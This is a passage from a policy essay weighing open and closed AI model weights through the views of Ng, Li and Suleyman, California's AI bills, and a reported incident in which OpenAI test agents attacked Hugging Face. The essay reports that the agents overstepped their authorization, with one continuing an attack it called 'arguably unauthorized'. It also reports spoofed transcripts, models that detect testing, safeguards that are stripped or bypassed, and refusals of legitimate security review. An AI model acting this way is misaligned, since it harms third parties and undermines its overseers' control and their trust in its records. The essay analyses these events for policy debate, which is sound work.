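The later reports also support Ng's point about secrecy. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much this mattered, and OpenAI restarted the tests within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion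 publicly.

Outside inspectors might have understood the signs sooner, but they would have needed OpenAI's records and access to its test environment, which publishing the weights would not have given them.

### Did Hugging Face need open weights?

Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Ng did. It advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

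Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, sounded more like Ng in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone, though his business depends on open models. His own company also managed with a weaker model, GLM 5.2, which was roughly on a par with GPT-5.5, while the attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model. A weaker model could be enough because reading a log is easier than breaking into a company.

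Ng's letter quotes David Sacks, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. That is an argument for Anthropic to loosen its refusals, not for open weights. If Anthropic had loosened them, Hugging Face could have analysed the attack with Claude. A protest by security experts in June 2026 has the same limitation, because they wanted access to two closed models. Nearly 150 of them signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to stop restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

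The June dispute does support Ng's argument in another way. The administration had used export controls to block the distribution of both models after it heard that people could get round Fable's guardrails. A security team that relied on a hosted model could therefore lose access because of a decision in Washington, but nobody can withdraw open weights that the team has already downloaded.

Ng soon had a similar experience. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), he describes asking Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker. Both refused, although OpenAI's model mapped out possible attacks before it stopped. His team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. He writes that he cannot think of any security benefit to refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

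There is a reason for the refusal, however. OpenWorker's code is public, so a thief who wanted to break into computers that run it could make the same request, and the model cannot verify who sent it. Ng could reply that the thief will simply use Kimi K3. If so, Anthropic's refusal protects nobody, but only because another company has already released a capable model.

Closed developers address this problem through trusted access. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. As of October, security teams, individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) for a level of access that covers incident response, so Anthropic does not have to predict who will need help.

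It aims to answer within two days, which is slow for a company already under attack, so companies would have to apply in advance. But running GLM 5.2 in an emergency also takes preparation, because somebody must already have suitable computers and know how to use them.

Trusted access might therefore have let Hugging Face analyse the logs, but it would not have provided everything that GLM 5.2 did. Anthropic's models may still refuse requests from approved users, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion. It also normally requires data retention, although some organisations have exemptions. A company whose logs contain its own passwords has good reason to keep them on its own systems.

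### Attackers can download GLM too

GLM 5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse requests, but it does not refuse requests from attackers either. When the organisation SaferAI tested it, the model refused none of the offensive tasks that Claude blocked, according to ZURB.

A single successful defence cannot show how often or how much open models help attackers. Amodei says usage data from closed models already show people attempting cyberattacks and biological attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, but nobody collects such data from downloaded models. When Hugging Face first described its intruder, it could not tell whether a hosted model or an open one was responsible.

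Ng wrote that open models had "almost caught up" with the closed frontier. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* notes that Moonshot does not claim to have reached the frontier with Kimi K3. According to the article, the model probably lacks the dangerous cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol, and releasing the weights makes sense at this level. If that is right, Kimi K3 is safe to release partly because it is behind the frontier. Ng's argument will be harder to make once open models have caught up, since anyone could then run something like the model that broke into Hugging Face.

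### Where the hammer comparison fails

A hammer hits what a person aims it at, but an AI agent can choose its own target. When OpenAI's staff asked their models to solve a set of test problems, the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. One wrote in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and concerned an unrelated service, but the attack continued. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

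The commentary in Ng's newsletter replied that humans had trained the models to find weaknesses, aimed them at a hacking test and removed safeguards. It concluded that "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." This rule is fair to OpenAI and keeps responsibility with the user, as Ng's argument requires. But using such a tool responsibly takes far more than good intentions. OpenAI had specialists, isolated machines and a security team, but still took days to connect the attack to its own agents. The records were also unreliable, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze. A person running a similar agent at home would be much less likely to keep it under control.

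It is also unclear how the law would treat an accident like this. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its laboratory. If the law is to regulate how models are used instead of the models themselves, it needs to address harm the user did not intend. In his letter, Ng calls the attack accidental and does not discuss who should be liable.

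Hugging Face was able to recover by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the passwords. Punishing misuse afterwards makes sense if victims can recover and offenders fear punishment. Those conditions may not hold in Amodei's example of an engineered virus that spreads for years before defenders catch up. This is why governments control explosives and dangerous pathogens as well as prosecuting the people who misuse them.

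Ng could answer that a language model is more like a chemistry textbook than a pathogen. That may be true of a particular model, but it depends on what the model can do, which somebody would have to test. A law that relied on such tests would again be regulating the technology.

### What Ng stands to gain

Ng asks what AI companies gain from fear, but he could also benefit financially from enthusiasm for AI and from open models. Besides DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, he has LearnVector, an education company he launched in the summer of 2026 with an investment from Coursera. He also founded AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. AI education sells better when the public is eager to use AI, and start-ups benefit from capable models that are free to download. OpenWorker can use models from any maker, so every good free model makes it more attractive. Ng mentioned OpenWorker and LearnVector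 in the letter where he urged readers to keep defending open weights.

Ng has far less at stake than Anthropic or OpenAI, and he is open about these ventures. He still stands to gain if people accept his conclusion, just as Anthropic does if they accept Amodei's.

### Would Ng keep anything closed?

Ng wrote that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions to harm oneself or others, or for help with clearly criminal acts. Providers can enforce that rule, though imperfectly, on a hosted model, but users can remove it from a downloaded one through fine-tuning, so it is hardest to enforce on the open models Ng defends.

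Refusing a request is also different from withholding a capability. Sutskever accepted that some level of capability would be too dangerous to release, but Ng's letters of July and August 2026 set no such limit, and he says that companies that call openness dangerous are wrong. If he thinks no model will ever be too dangerous to release, he offers little evidence for that forecast. If he thinks even such a dangerous model should be released because defenders would have it too, the Hugging Face case gives him some support on computer networks, but it provides no evidence about defending against disease.

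## Why does Fei-Fei Li defend open research, and how does her case differ from Ng's?

Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed the same California bill, and both complain that public debate about AI has drifted into science fiction. But Li mostly defends people who want to study models, and Ng those who want to use them. Li worries that only a few companies can now afford to build the most capable AI or examine it closely, which leaves universities and public bodies unable to extend the science or check the companies' claims. Open weights would solve only part of that problem, and some remedies she has backed apply to closed models too.

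### What an open dataset made possible

Li started ImageNet in 2006, when most researchers in her field were looking for better algorithms. Her team collected, cleaned and labelled about 15 million images, according to Huxiu's Chinese digest of an interview she gave to the Hoover Institution. She let other researchers download the images, and an annual contest compared how well programs recognised what was in them.

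In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, his supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, and Ilya Sutskever, all at the University of Toronto, won the contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Much of the field then switched to neural networks, which led to today's language models.

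The Toronto group's success is the best example Li could have, because a small university team changed the field without a company's permission or budget. However, it supports open data rather than open weights, since the group trained its own model. It also shows that openness speeds up AI, not that it makes AI safer. Anyone who shares the fear in Sutskever's 2016 email could read the story as a warning, since free data let three people leap ahead of everyone else.

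### Who can afford to look

A group like the one in Toronto could not do the same at the frontier now. Li told Scientific American in June 2026 that AI research needs computing, data and talent, and that all three are "rapidly being concentrated in private sectors" (Nuwer (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li*). She thinks the companies are doing good work with these resources, but she does not think the arrangement can last, because companies depend on basic science they have little reason to pay for and on people universities train. She said federal spending on science has not grown for many years.

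Her main remedy is public computing. She served on the federal task force that designed the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers, data and software for researchers outside the large companies. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, and a year later the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot. In the Hoover interview, Li was still calling for public resources for universities and the public sector.

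Her colleague James Landay explains why downloading a model does not remove the need for this. Landay, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which Li co-founded, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution", according to Stanford HAI. Researchers with only the weights cannot trace how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. They also lack the computers to train a new design at full scale and find out whether it behaves differently. He wants universities to build leading systems themselves.

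Ng would have most of what he wants if companies kept releasing good weights and governments left them alone, but Li would still need a government to spend money. Her policy also has a drawback that Ng's lacks, because if universities train frontier models, there will be more organisations in the race that Bostrom worried about and more places from which somebody could steal the weights. Researchers who only want to check a company's claims need much less computing, because they run a finished model instead of training one, but they do need access to it.

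### The case against SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Fortune (2024), their developers would have had to run safety tests for catastrophic harms, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and take steps to limit the risks they found. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely.

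On 6 August, three weeks before the state Assembly approved the bill, Li attacked it in an opinion article (Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*). First, she objected that it held a model's original developer liable when someone else misused the model. She argued that no developer, especially a "budding" one, can foresee every use, so developers would become defensive and release less. Second, she objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a kill switch, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might be deleted. Third, she thought the bill would badly hurt universities, whose students learn by studying open-weight models.

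The shutdown objection is the weakest of the three. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), amendments limited key duties, including the duty to be able to shut a model down, to models "controlled by the developer". Developers would therefore not have needed the ability to shut down a copy that a student had downloaded to a laptop.

Li's argument about liability was stronger, though she overstated it. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, so they would not have been liable for every misuse. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a large model would have become responsible for the result. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care over the altered version as well. This protected the budding programmers Li mentioned, but it left the responsibility with companies such as Meta, which cannot supervise thousands of strangers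 fine-tuning its weights. Meta's lawyers might well have advised it to stop releasing weights, and Li's students would then have lost their models even though the bill imposed no duties on the students.

That result would have been bad for some models but not others. Most small alterations are harmless, but removing a model's refusals also costs far less than $10 million. If the original developer isn't responsible for that foreseeable change, it is hard to see who would be, since the person who makes it may be anonymous. The bill's supporters wanted developers to consider such changes before releasing a model.

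Li also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary. She conceded that academic models fell below it, but said they would cross it if governments funded universities as she wanted. That is true, but a university's model would be as dangerous as a company's with the same abilities, so it's unclear why the university should be exempt from testing. Her article does not mention that the bill provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

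Li's last complaint was that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, which she regarded as the real harms. Separate laws can address those. Deepfakes are also an awkward example for someone defending open models, because anyone who runs an image generator on their own computer can leave out its filters.

Other AI researchers disagreed with her. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" in Fortune (2024) and thought it would encourage safety research. Hinton also supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes. After legislators made many of them, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it was not certain. Eight members of Congress, however, urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, sided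 with Li in opposing it.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said it was too broad and that a future bill should focus on AI used in high-risk settings, which sounds closer to Ng's preference for regulating applications. He also asked Li and two others to work out what California should do instead.

### The California report

Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Li was one of more than twenty contributors and may not agree with every sentence, but she put her name to a report that gives much more weight to catastrophic risk than her article did.

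The group wrote that evidence had grown since the veto, and even since its March draft, that models might help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and that people might lose control of AI systems. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Some models could also tell when they were being tested, so tests might make them look safer than they were.

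The group advised officials to judge models by their marginal risk, for example by comparing them with what a search engine already provides. But it did not think officials had to wait for a disaster, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode. The group therefore disagreed with the industry letter of July 2026, which favored waiting for demonstrated harms. Its reasoning is closer to Amodei's than to Ng's, although it did not recommend mandatory tests like those Amodei proposes.

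Most of the evidence about weapons came from the companies' own publications, and the group did not want the public to have to take the companies' word for it. Its motto was "trust but verify". The group cited the tobacco industry, where suppressing independent research left consumers uninformed and led to years of litigation. It also cited oil companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally. It said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

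They proposed several ways to check. Developers would publish information about their training data, safety practices and tests before release. The law would protect employees who reported dangers. Outside evaluators would get a "safe harbor", which protects researchers who test a model for faults in good faith from punishment for breaking the company's terms of use. They also proposed collecting reports of harm after release, as regulators do for medicines.

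All these measures work on closed models. An evaluator can test Claude through Anthropic's service without holding its weights, and a whistleblower can reveal information that outsiders wouldn't find in the weights. For instance, the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face were in OpenAI's records, not in any weights. Outside evaluation would also help settle whether the laboratories exaggerate the danger, as Ng claims.

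The group's examples of frontier models include both open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the eight principles in their summary treats the two kinds differently. That is even-handed, but it leaves open what to do if evaluators find a dangerous capability in weights that have already been released.

The group also called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and wanted officials to update them as the technology changed. Ten months earlier, Li had cited the threshold in SB 1047 as an argument against the bill.

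### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. It took effect in January and builds on the group's recommendations, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, release reports on their models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, as the California Legislature's analysis explains. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute.

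SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for what other people do with their models. A company can therefore comply and still release its weights, so the law is much easier to reconcile with Li's 2024 article. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, not to small start-ups.

The drawback is that SB 53 does less to prevent harm. A company that has published its framework and test results may still release a model that many people consider too dangerous. The law also doesn't require companies to admit outside evaluators, although independent checking was central to the group's advice. METR needed OpenAI's permission to examine the Hugging Face attack from inside the company's offices.

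### Physics and uranium

Li and Ng appeared with Hinton at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Ng repeated his accusation that the AI companies were spreading fear. Li instead called the choice between open and closed artificial, according to *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026). She gave the example of nuclear physics, where scientists generally publish their papers but governments tightly control materials such as uranium.

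The comparison supports open research well, but it doesn't specify what counts as uranium in AI. If it is the chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few companies, then governments should control chips, as Amodei wants, and could be more relaxed about models. If it is the weights of a model that can help make a weapon, then Li's example is an argument for restricting them, close to the one Stuart Russell made with uranium in the Senate. Weights would be even harder to control than uranium, because copies cost nothing. Nuclear research is also not completely open, since governments keep bomb designs secret.

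Li, like Ng, called AI a tool at the conference, and she agreed with him that fear leads to bad policy. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* quotes her asking for "science, not science fiction" in the debate. But her uranium example, unlike Ng's comparison with a hammer, allows that some things should stay under control however responsible their users are.

Hinton's objection applies to both Li and Ng. He said every industry would like to escape regulation, and that people wrongly think of regulation as the brakes on AI when it is the steering wheel. Li's work in California suggests that she would accept some regulation, at least if it consists of disclosure and outside checks.

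### What World Labs keeps to itself

Li had a business interest in SB 1047 as well as a scientific one. She had co-founded World Labs in early 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space, and it soon raised $230 million, enough to train a model above the bill's threshold. One of its main investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. The note introducing her article called her a computer scientist and did not mention the company. She had argued for public research long before she founded a start-up, so the investment does not explain her views, but readers should have known about it.

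World Labs has been less open than the research Li defends. It released Spark, a program for displaying three-dimensional scenes in a web browser, as open-source software. But when it launched its first commercial model, Marble, in November 2025, it offered the model as a hosted service and did not release the weights. OpenAI made much the same choice with GPT-3, and a company that has to pay for its computing has an obvious reason to do so. But a university lab trying to study Marble would have faced the same obstacle Li complains about. In the Hoover interview, Li acknowledged that simulations useful for robotics and medicine can also produce deepfakes, and said that lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and engineers should work together on defences.

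AMD's purchase could make World Labs more open, because a chipmaker can afford to give models away if they lead people to buy its chips. World Labs has promised to keep making open models, and its future releases will show whether those include its best ones. The purchase also gives Li a new stake in the national research resource she has long campaigned for, since it would need many more chips and AMD already supplies them for some of the US government's largest supercomputers.

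## What does Suleyman's containment thesis imply for open models?

Li's comparison with uranium assumes that governments can control a dangerous thing once they agree what it is. Mustafa Suleyman doubts that they can do this with AI, though he thinks they have to. He argues this in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar while running Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded. He expects open models to be one of the ways power spreads, but he thinks trying to stop that spread could also be dangerous.

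### How technologies get away from their makers

Suleyman thinks nearly every basic technology gets cheaper and easier to use until everyone has it. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he gave the hand axe, fire, steam and electricity as examples. He thinks the makers then lose control of what people do with the technology. An extract from the book, reproduced by Rowe (2025) in *FROM THE PAGE*, describes how Thomas Edison invented the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted to play music.

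These examples mix two kinds of spread. Almost everyone uses electricity, but few people own a power station, and the company that owns one can cut off a customer. Hosted AI models spread this way. Open weights spread more like the hand axe, because each owner has the whole tool. So even if technologies get cheaper, that doesn't show that everyone will end up with the weights. The falling price of computing is a better reason to expect it. Suleyman told Marketplace that only 20 organisations could train really powerful models in 2023, and that 200 million people would likely, or even inevitably, be able to do so within a decade. If he is right, keeping weights closed only delays the spread of powerful models.

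Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, will be harder to live with than earlier technologies because they share four features, listed in a review on the website Prometheus Root. The first is asymmetry, meaning that a small group can do what once took a state. The second is "hyper-evolution", in which a research result becomes a product within months. The third is "omni-use", meaning that one model can draft a legal brief or write malware. The fourth is autonomy, as the tools increasingly act without a person approving each step.

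As a result, power moves from governments to small groups and perhaps to individuals. Suleyman compares this with social media, which gave millions of people the reach of a newspaper without a publisher's legal responsibility. He expects AI to let individuals act with the power of an organisation or even a state.

Suleyman predicts that some governments will turn to "technologically charged authoritarianism" to slow the spread of the technology, according to Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* (2025). He also expects AI to "turbocharge surveillance", which would make this easier for them.

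### The narrow path

Suleyman therefore sees a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia. "Complete openness" would push humanity off it, he writes, but "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia". He doesn't think giving up new technology would resolve the dilemma either, because stagnant societies tend to collapse and the world needs what AI could do for energy and medicine.

Suleyman's answer is containment, which he defines in the book as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage. He says this includes, in some circumstances, stopping a technology from proliferating in the first place. But a reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology estimates that three-quarters of the book is spent arguing that containment is not possible, and calls the policy proposals its most problematic part. Suleyman said "Yes, exactly" when Marketplace's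 interviewer asked whether he was arguing for containment while also making the case that it was to some extent impossible.

The narrow path is too vague to guide model releases. Hardly anyone defends "complete" openness, and nobody defends "overreach", so Ng and Amodei could both claim to be on the path. Whether a particular model should be open depends on where the path's edges are.

### The steps that affect access

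The book ends with ten steps towards containment, most of which concern companies, governments, treaties and public pressure in general. Two of the steps listed in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* directly concern who gets a powerful model.

One of Suleyman's proposals is audits. In September 2023, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the law should require developers to disclose the size of their latest models and should set standards for harmful capabilities, such as coaching someone to make a biological weapon. He preferred professional security testers to university researchers as outside examiners, because a researcher might soon take a laboratory's secrets to a competitor. A testing firm has a commercial reason to keep those secrets, but can still say publicly whether the laboratory met the standard.

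The other step is to use choke points in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips for AI, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines essential to making them, so governments can slow the whole field by restricting a few companies. Suleyman wants to use the time gained to improve defences, test off switches or pass a law. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he also suggested that the thinking behind export controls on China could apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

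He told Axios that governments should license powerful systems as well, and cited aircraft, which are "unbelievably safe" because of strict licensing.

These measures don't amount to a ban on open weights. An auditor can examine a model before release whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights, and a licence could permit publication. Chip controls, however, mostly restrict training. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the controls can only limit how many people have the computers to run it.

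### "Naive open source"

Suleyman was more specific about open models on the podcast, where he objected to "naive open source", by which he meant continuing to release every new generation of frontier models without asking what it can do. He said this would rapidly spread "state-like powers" and put destabilising tools "in the hands of absolutely everybody". He had been criticised a lot for this view and thought his critics had missed that he was talking about future models.

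He had no objection to Llama 2, which Meta had released that July. He concluded that the release had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, given how much dangerous information was already on the web. "I think it's actually good that they're out there," he said of such models. He also thought that letting people experiment with open models was the easiest way to persuade them that AI mattered, and more effective than theoretical arguments about superintelligence.

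This is the marginal-risk test that OpenAI later applied to gpt-oss, and it gives a sensible answer for Llama 2. Suleyman is less clear about when he would expect the answer to change. He put the danger of naive open source "in 20 years' time", but said it would come from models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023. He then predicted that developers would train models a thousand times larger within three years, which is three orders of magnitude by 2026. His own forecast therefore puts today's models in the range that worried him, which matters to anyone who quotes him as relaxed about open models.

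Size is also an unreliable measure of a model's capability. Suleyman pointed out that models with about 2 billion parameters were getting results similar to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. An audit would miss this improvement if it counted parameters, and would do better to measure the computing used in training, which he thought had not fallen nearly as much.

Two of his other judgements made open release look safer than it was. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said it was trivial to strip a downloaded model of its safety training, Suleyman replied that it was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise. Lermen and colleagues' cheap experiment on Llama 2 suggests otherwise. He also expected open models to stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years, but Kimi K3 nearly caught up in less than three years. Neither mistake affects his verdict on Llama 2, which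 was too weak to be very dangerous even without its refusals. But they strengthen his case against releasing future models, because a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Suleyman acknowledged that he had "a bit of a total conflict of interest." Inflection had raised over a billion dollars and expected to have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running by December, so restrictions on free models would have helped it. He hoped that other people would make the argument too. Wiblin, who did not run an AI company, said he agreed with him.

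Wiblin also asked whether Inflection was speeding up the race that the book warned about. Suleyman replied that the incentives to build such models were overwhelming, so they would appear whether or not he took part. Meta could say the same about releasing weights. If the argument excuses Inflection for training a large model, Suleyman needs to explain why it doesn't also excuse Meta for publishing one. The best reason is probably that Inflection could switch its model off, while Meta couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

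Suleyman made his most important concession when someone compared attempts at control to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He called this "a very good rebuttal" and "absolutely spot on". He still thought people had to discuss control, and said the aim was to make things as hard as possible for bad actors. But *The Coming Wave* calls for "watertight answers". Making things harder is worthwhile against fraud, where every crime prevented is a gain. It also makes an attack with an engineered pandemic less likely, but a single failure could kill millions.

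### From stopping the spread to controlling the system

In the same interview, Suleyman said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence, and that the obsession with superintelligence had been a "seismic distraction" from more practical problems. He moved to Microsoft in 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the company's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train. Those limits ended in autumn 2025, and on 6 November Suleyman announced that he would lead Microsoft's new superintelligence team.

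In his essay of that day, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he promises AI that stays under human control and always works in people's interests. He would restrict its autonomy and build it for particular fields instead of making one system that can do everything. His main example is a medical system that solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. He thinks narrower systems like this are easier to contain.

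In this essay, Suleyman now explains containment differently, as "secure and control", and he wants to secure a machine that keeps getting smarter than the people in charge of it. Alignment is the separate task of making the machine care enough about humans not to harm them. He mentions "bad actors" and "crazy garage tinkerers" only in passing and doesn't discuss open weights.

In January 2026 Suleyman went further and argued on X that containment must come before alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He now used "containment" to mean enforceable limits on what a system can do by itself, and he dismissed alignment without such limits as "asking nicely".

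The book was largely about limiting who gets a technology, while the later statements are about limiting what it does. A developer can succeed at one and fail at the other. OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, so they had not spread, but it still lost control of them. GLM 5.2 was available to anyone who wanted it, and Hugging Face ran a copy on its own machines without trouble.

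Releasing weights still makes the second kind of containment harder, because everyone who downloads an agent has to limit its tools themselves, and some will not. In the essay, Suleyman says that all of humanity will have to contain superintelligence constantly, which would be very hard if millions of people have copies. His later view therefore supports closed weights for very capable autonomous agents but gives much less reason to withhold a narrow model that reads X-rays, though he has not drawn this distinction himself.

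The attack on Hugging Face made Suleyman more insistent on controlling AI systems. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, he wants to reduce their autonomy, limit their access to tools and keep them inside their intended environment. Microsoft's new Humanist AI Code of Conduct provides for independent checks, sets thresholds based on training compute and calls for messages between models to remain understandable to people. Microsoft can enforce that last rule on its own servers, but someone who downloaded a model could remove it by fine-tuning.

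### Distillation and the July letter

In the spring of 2026 Suleyman criticised distilling other companies' models, a shortcut that many makers of open models take. Microsoft was building its own models, called MAI, to depend less on OpenAI, and he refused to let his team use distillation. Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* describes this as part of a plan to catch up with the leaders and run models more cheaply than they do.

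Suleyman objected to the quality of distilled models. He told Semafor that distilling means you have "stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge". The reporter presented this as a reason for businesses not to rely on cheap Chinese open models, arguing that distilled models can do well at narrow tasks but fall behind on general ones. Neither argument concerns safety. If open models are much weaker than they look, releasing them is less dangerous, which counts slightly against restricting them.

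It has also fared badly as a prediction. Kimi K3 appeared within about two months. Microsoft trained MAI without distillation, and independent benchmarks put it at about the level of DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*.

In July, Microsoft signed the industry letter defending open weights and distillation. A few days later, Suleyman said the company was considering releasing the weights of some MAI models, as 杨 reports in *AI战略或将转向，报道：中国AI崛起下，微软考虑支持“开放权重”AI模型*. He described this as a pragmatic way to give customers the best performance. Microsoft had already released open-weight versions of Phi, an earlier family of models.

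Suleyman could release MAI without contradicting what he said in 2023. If it is no stronger than a model anyone can already download, publishing it adds little risk, as he argued for Llama 2. The letter's preference for waiting until harms are demonstrated is harder to reconcile with his book, or with his remark to Axios that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation".

Microsoft's business interest explains the letter more easily than Suleyman's thesis does. The Decoder observes that the company earns money from Azure, its cloud service, whichever models customers run there, and that a market with many models stops any one laboratory from becoming strong enough to threaten Microsoft. The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* that the public wouldn't tolerate a few companies "doing all of the learning for the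 world". His warning resembles Suleyman's fear of centralised power, but it is also a complaint about Microsoft's competitors.

### Does the nuclear example apply to files?

Suleyman's best example of containment is nuclear weapons. He told Marketplace that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from eleven to seven. The usual count is nine, but he is right that few countries have the bomb and that some have given it up. He attributes this to decades of monitoring enrichment plants and restricting access to materials and knowledge.

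He also explained how AI differs from nuclear weapons, which are expensive and complicated and require their makers to handle dangerous radioactive material. AI software is cheap and available to millions. The difference is greatest for released weights, because anyone who obtains them has the finished product, while a country that obtains a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, and inspectors may notice the plant.

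The nuclear comparison fits training better than it fits published models. Governments can count and inspect the data centres that train frontier models, somewhat as they do enrichment plants. The comparison therefore supports controls on who trains the most powerful models and whether they publish them, but not the idea that a model can be contained after publication. Even the controls on training will weaken if Suleyman is right that 200 million people will eventually be able to train such models.

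Suleyman was more hopeful when he spoke to Axios. He said humans would keep control because AI runs on chips and fibre-optic cables, and that even for a fully open-source model the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". The police can make a large website remove a file, but they have had much less success in stopping people from sharing pirated films. A model that someone has already saved also doesn't need the internet to run.

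Aircraft are a poor guide for the same reason, since regulators can ground an unsafe type of aeroplane but not a downloaded model.

### Who contains the containers?

Once dangerous weights are in circulation, a government could remove them only by finding the copies on private computers, which would take the kind of surveillance that Suleyman fears. It can prevent the release by watching just a few developers and data centres. The best argument for acting early that his book supports is that this lighter control could avoid the need for much heavier control later.

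Under containment, however, developers keep the powerful models, and governments decide which developers may have them. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the misuse of centralised power was an "equally bad" threat. The nuclear example should therefore worry him, since containment succeeded there by leaving the bombs with the few states that had them.

Containment could avoid this if no single body controlled everything. A developer could hold the weights but need a licence to deploy or release the model. The government could refuse the licence without having the model, and independent auditors could publish their findings about both. Suleyman's steps include most of these arrangements. They would work only if the auditors could see everything they asked for and the government could not quietly take the model for its own use.

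Suleyman's own experience shows how hard outside oversight is to arrange. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. He later spent two years helping set up an outside ethics board for Google, with nine members who could not block anything and would have seen only what the company showed them. It collapsed within a week in a dispute over one member's views. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then abandoned a plan to make DeepMind a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," Suleyman said of outside oversight. He said he was "really stuck" when Wiblin asked what realistic step would give society more say in what the laboratories do.

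He has been more willing to make promises about his own laboratory. In December 2025 he pledged that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened humanity. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* calls this pledge unusually explicit for the industry. Microsoft would presumably decide for itself when a system had become that dangerous. The checks in its code of conduct would make the pledge more credible if the people who carry them out could publish their findings without Microsoft's permission.

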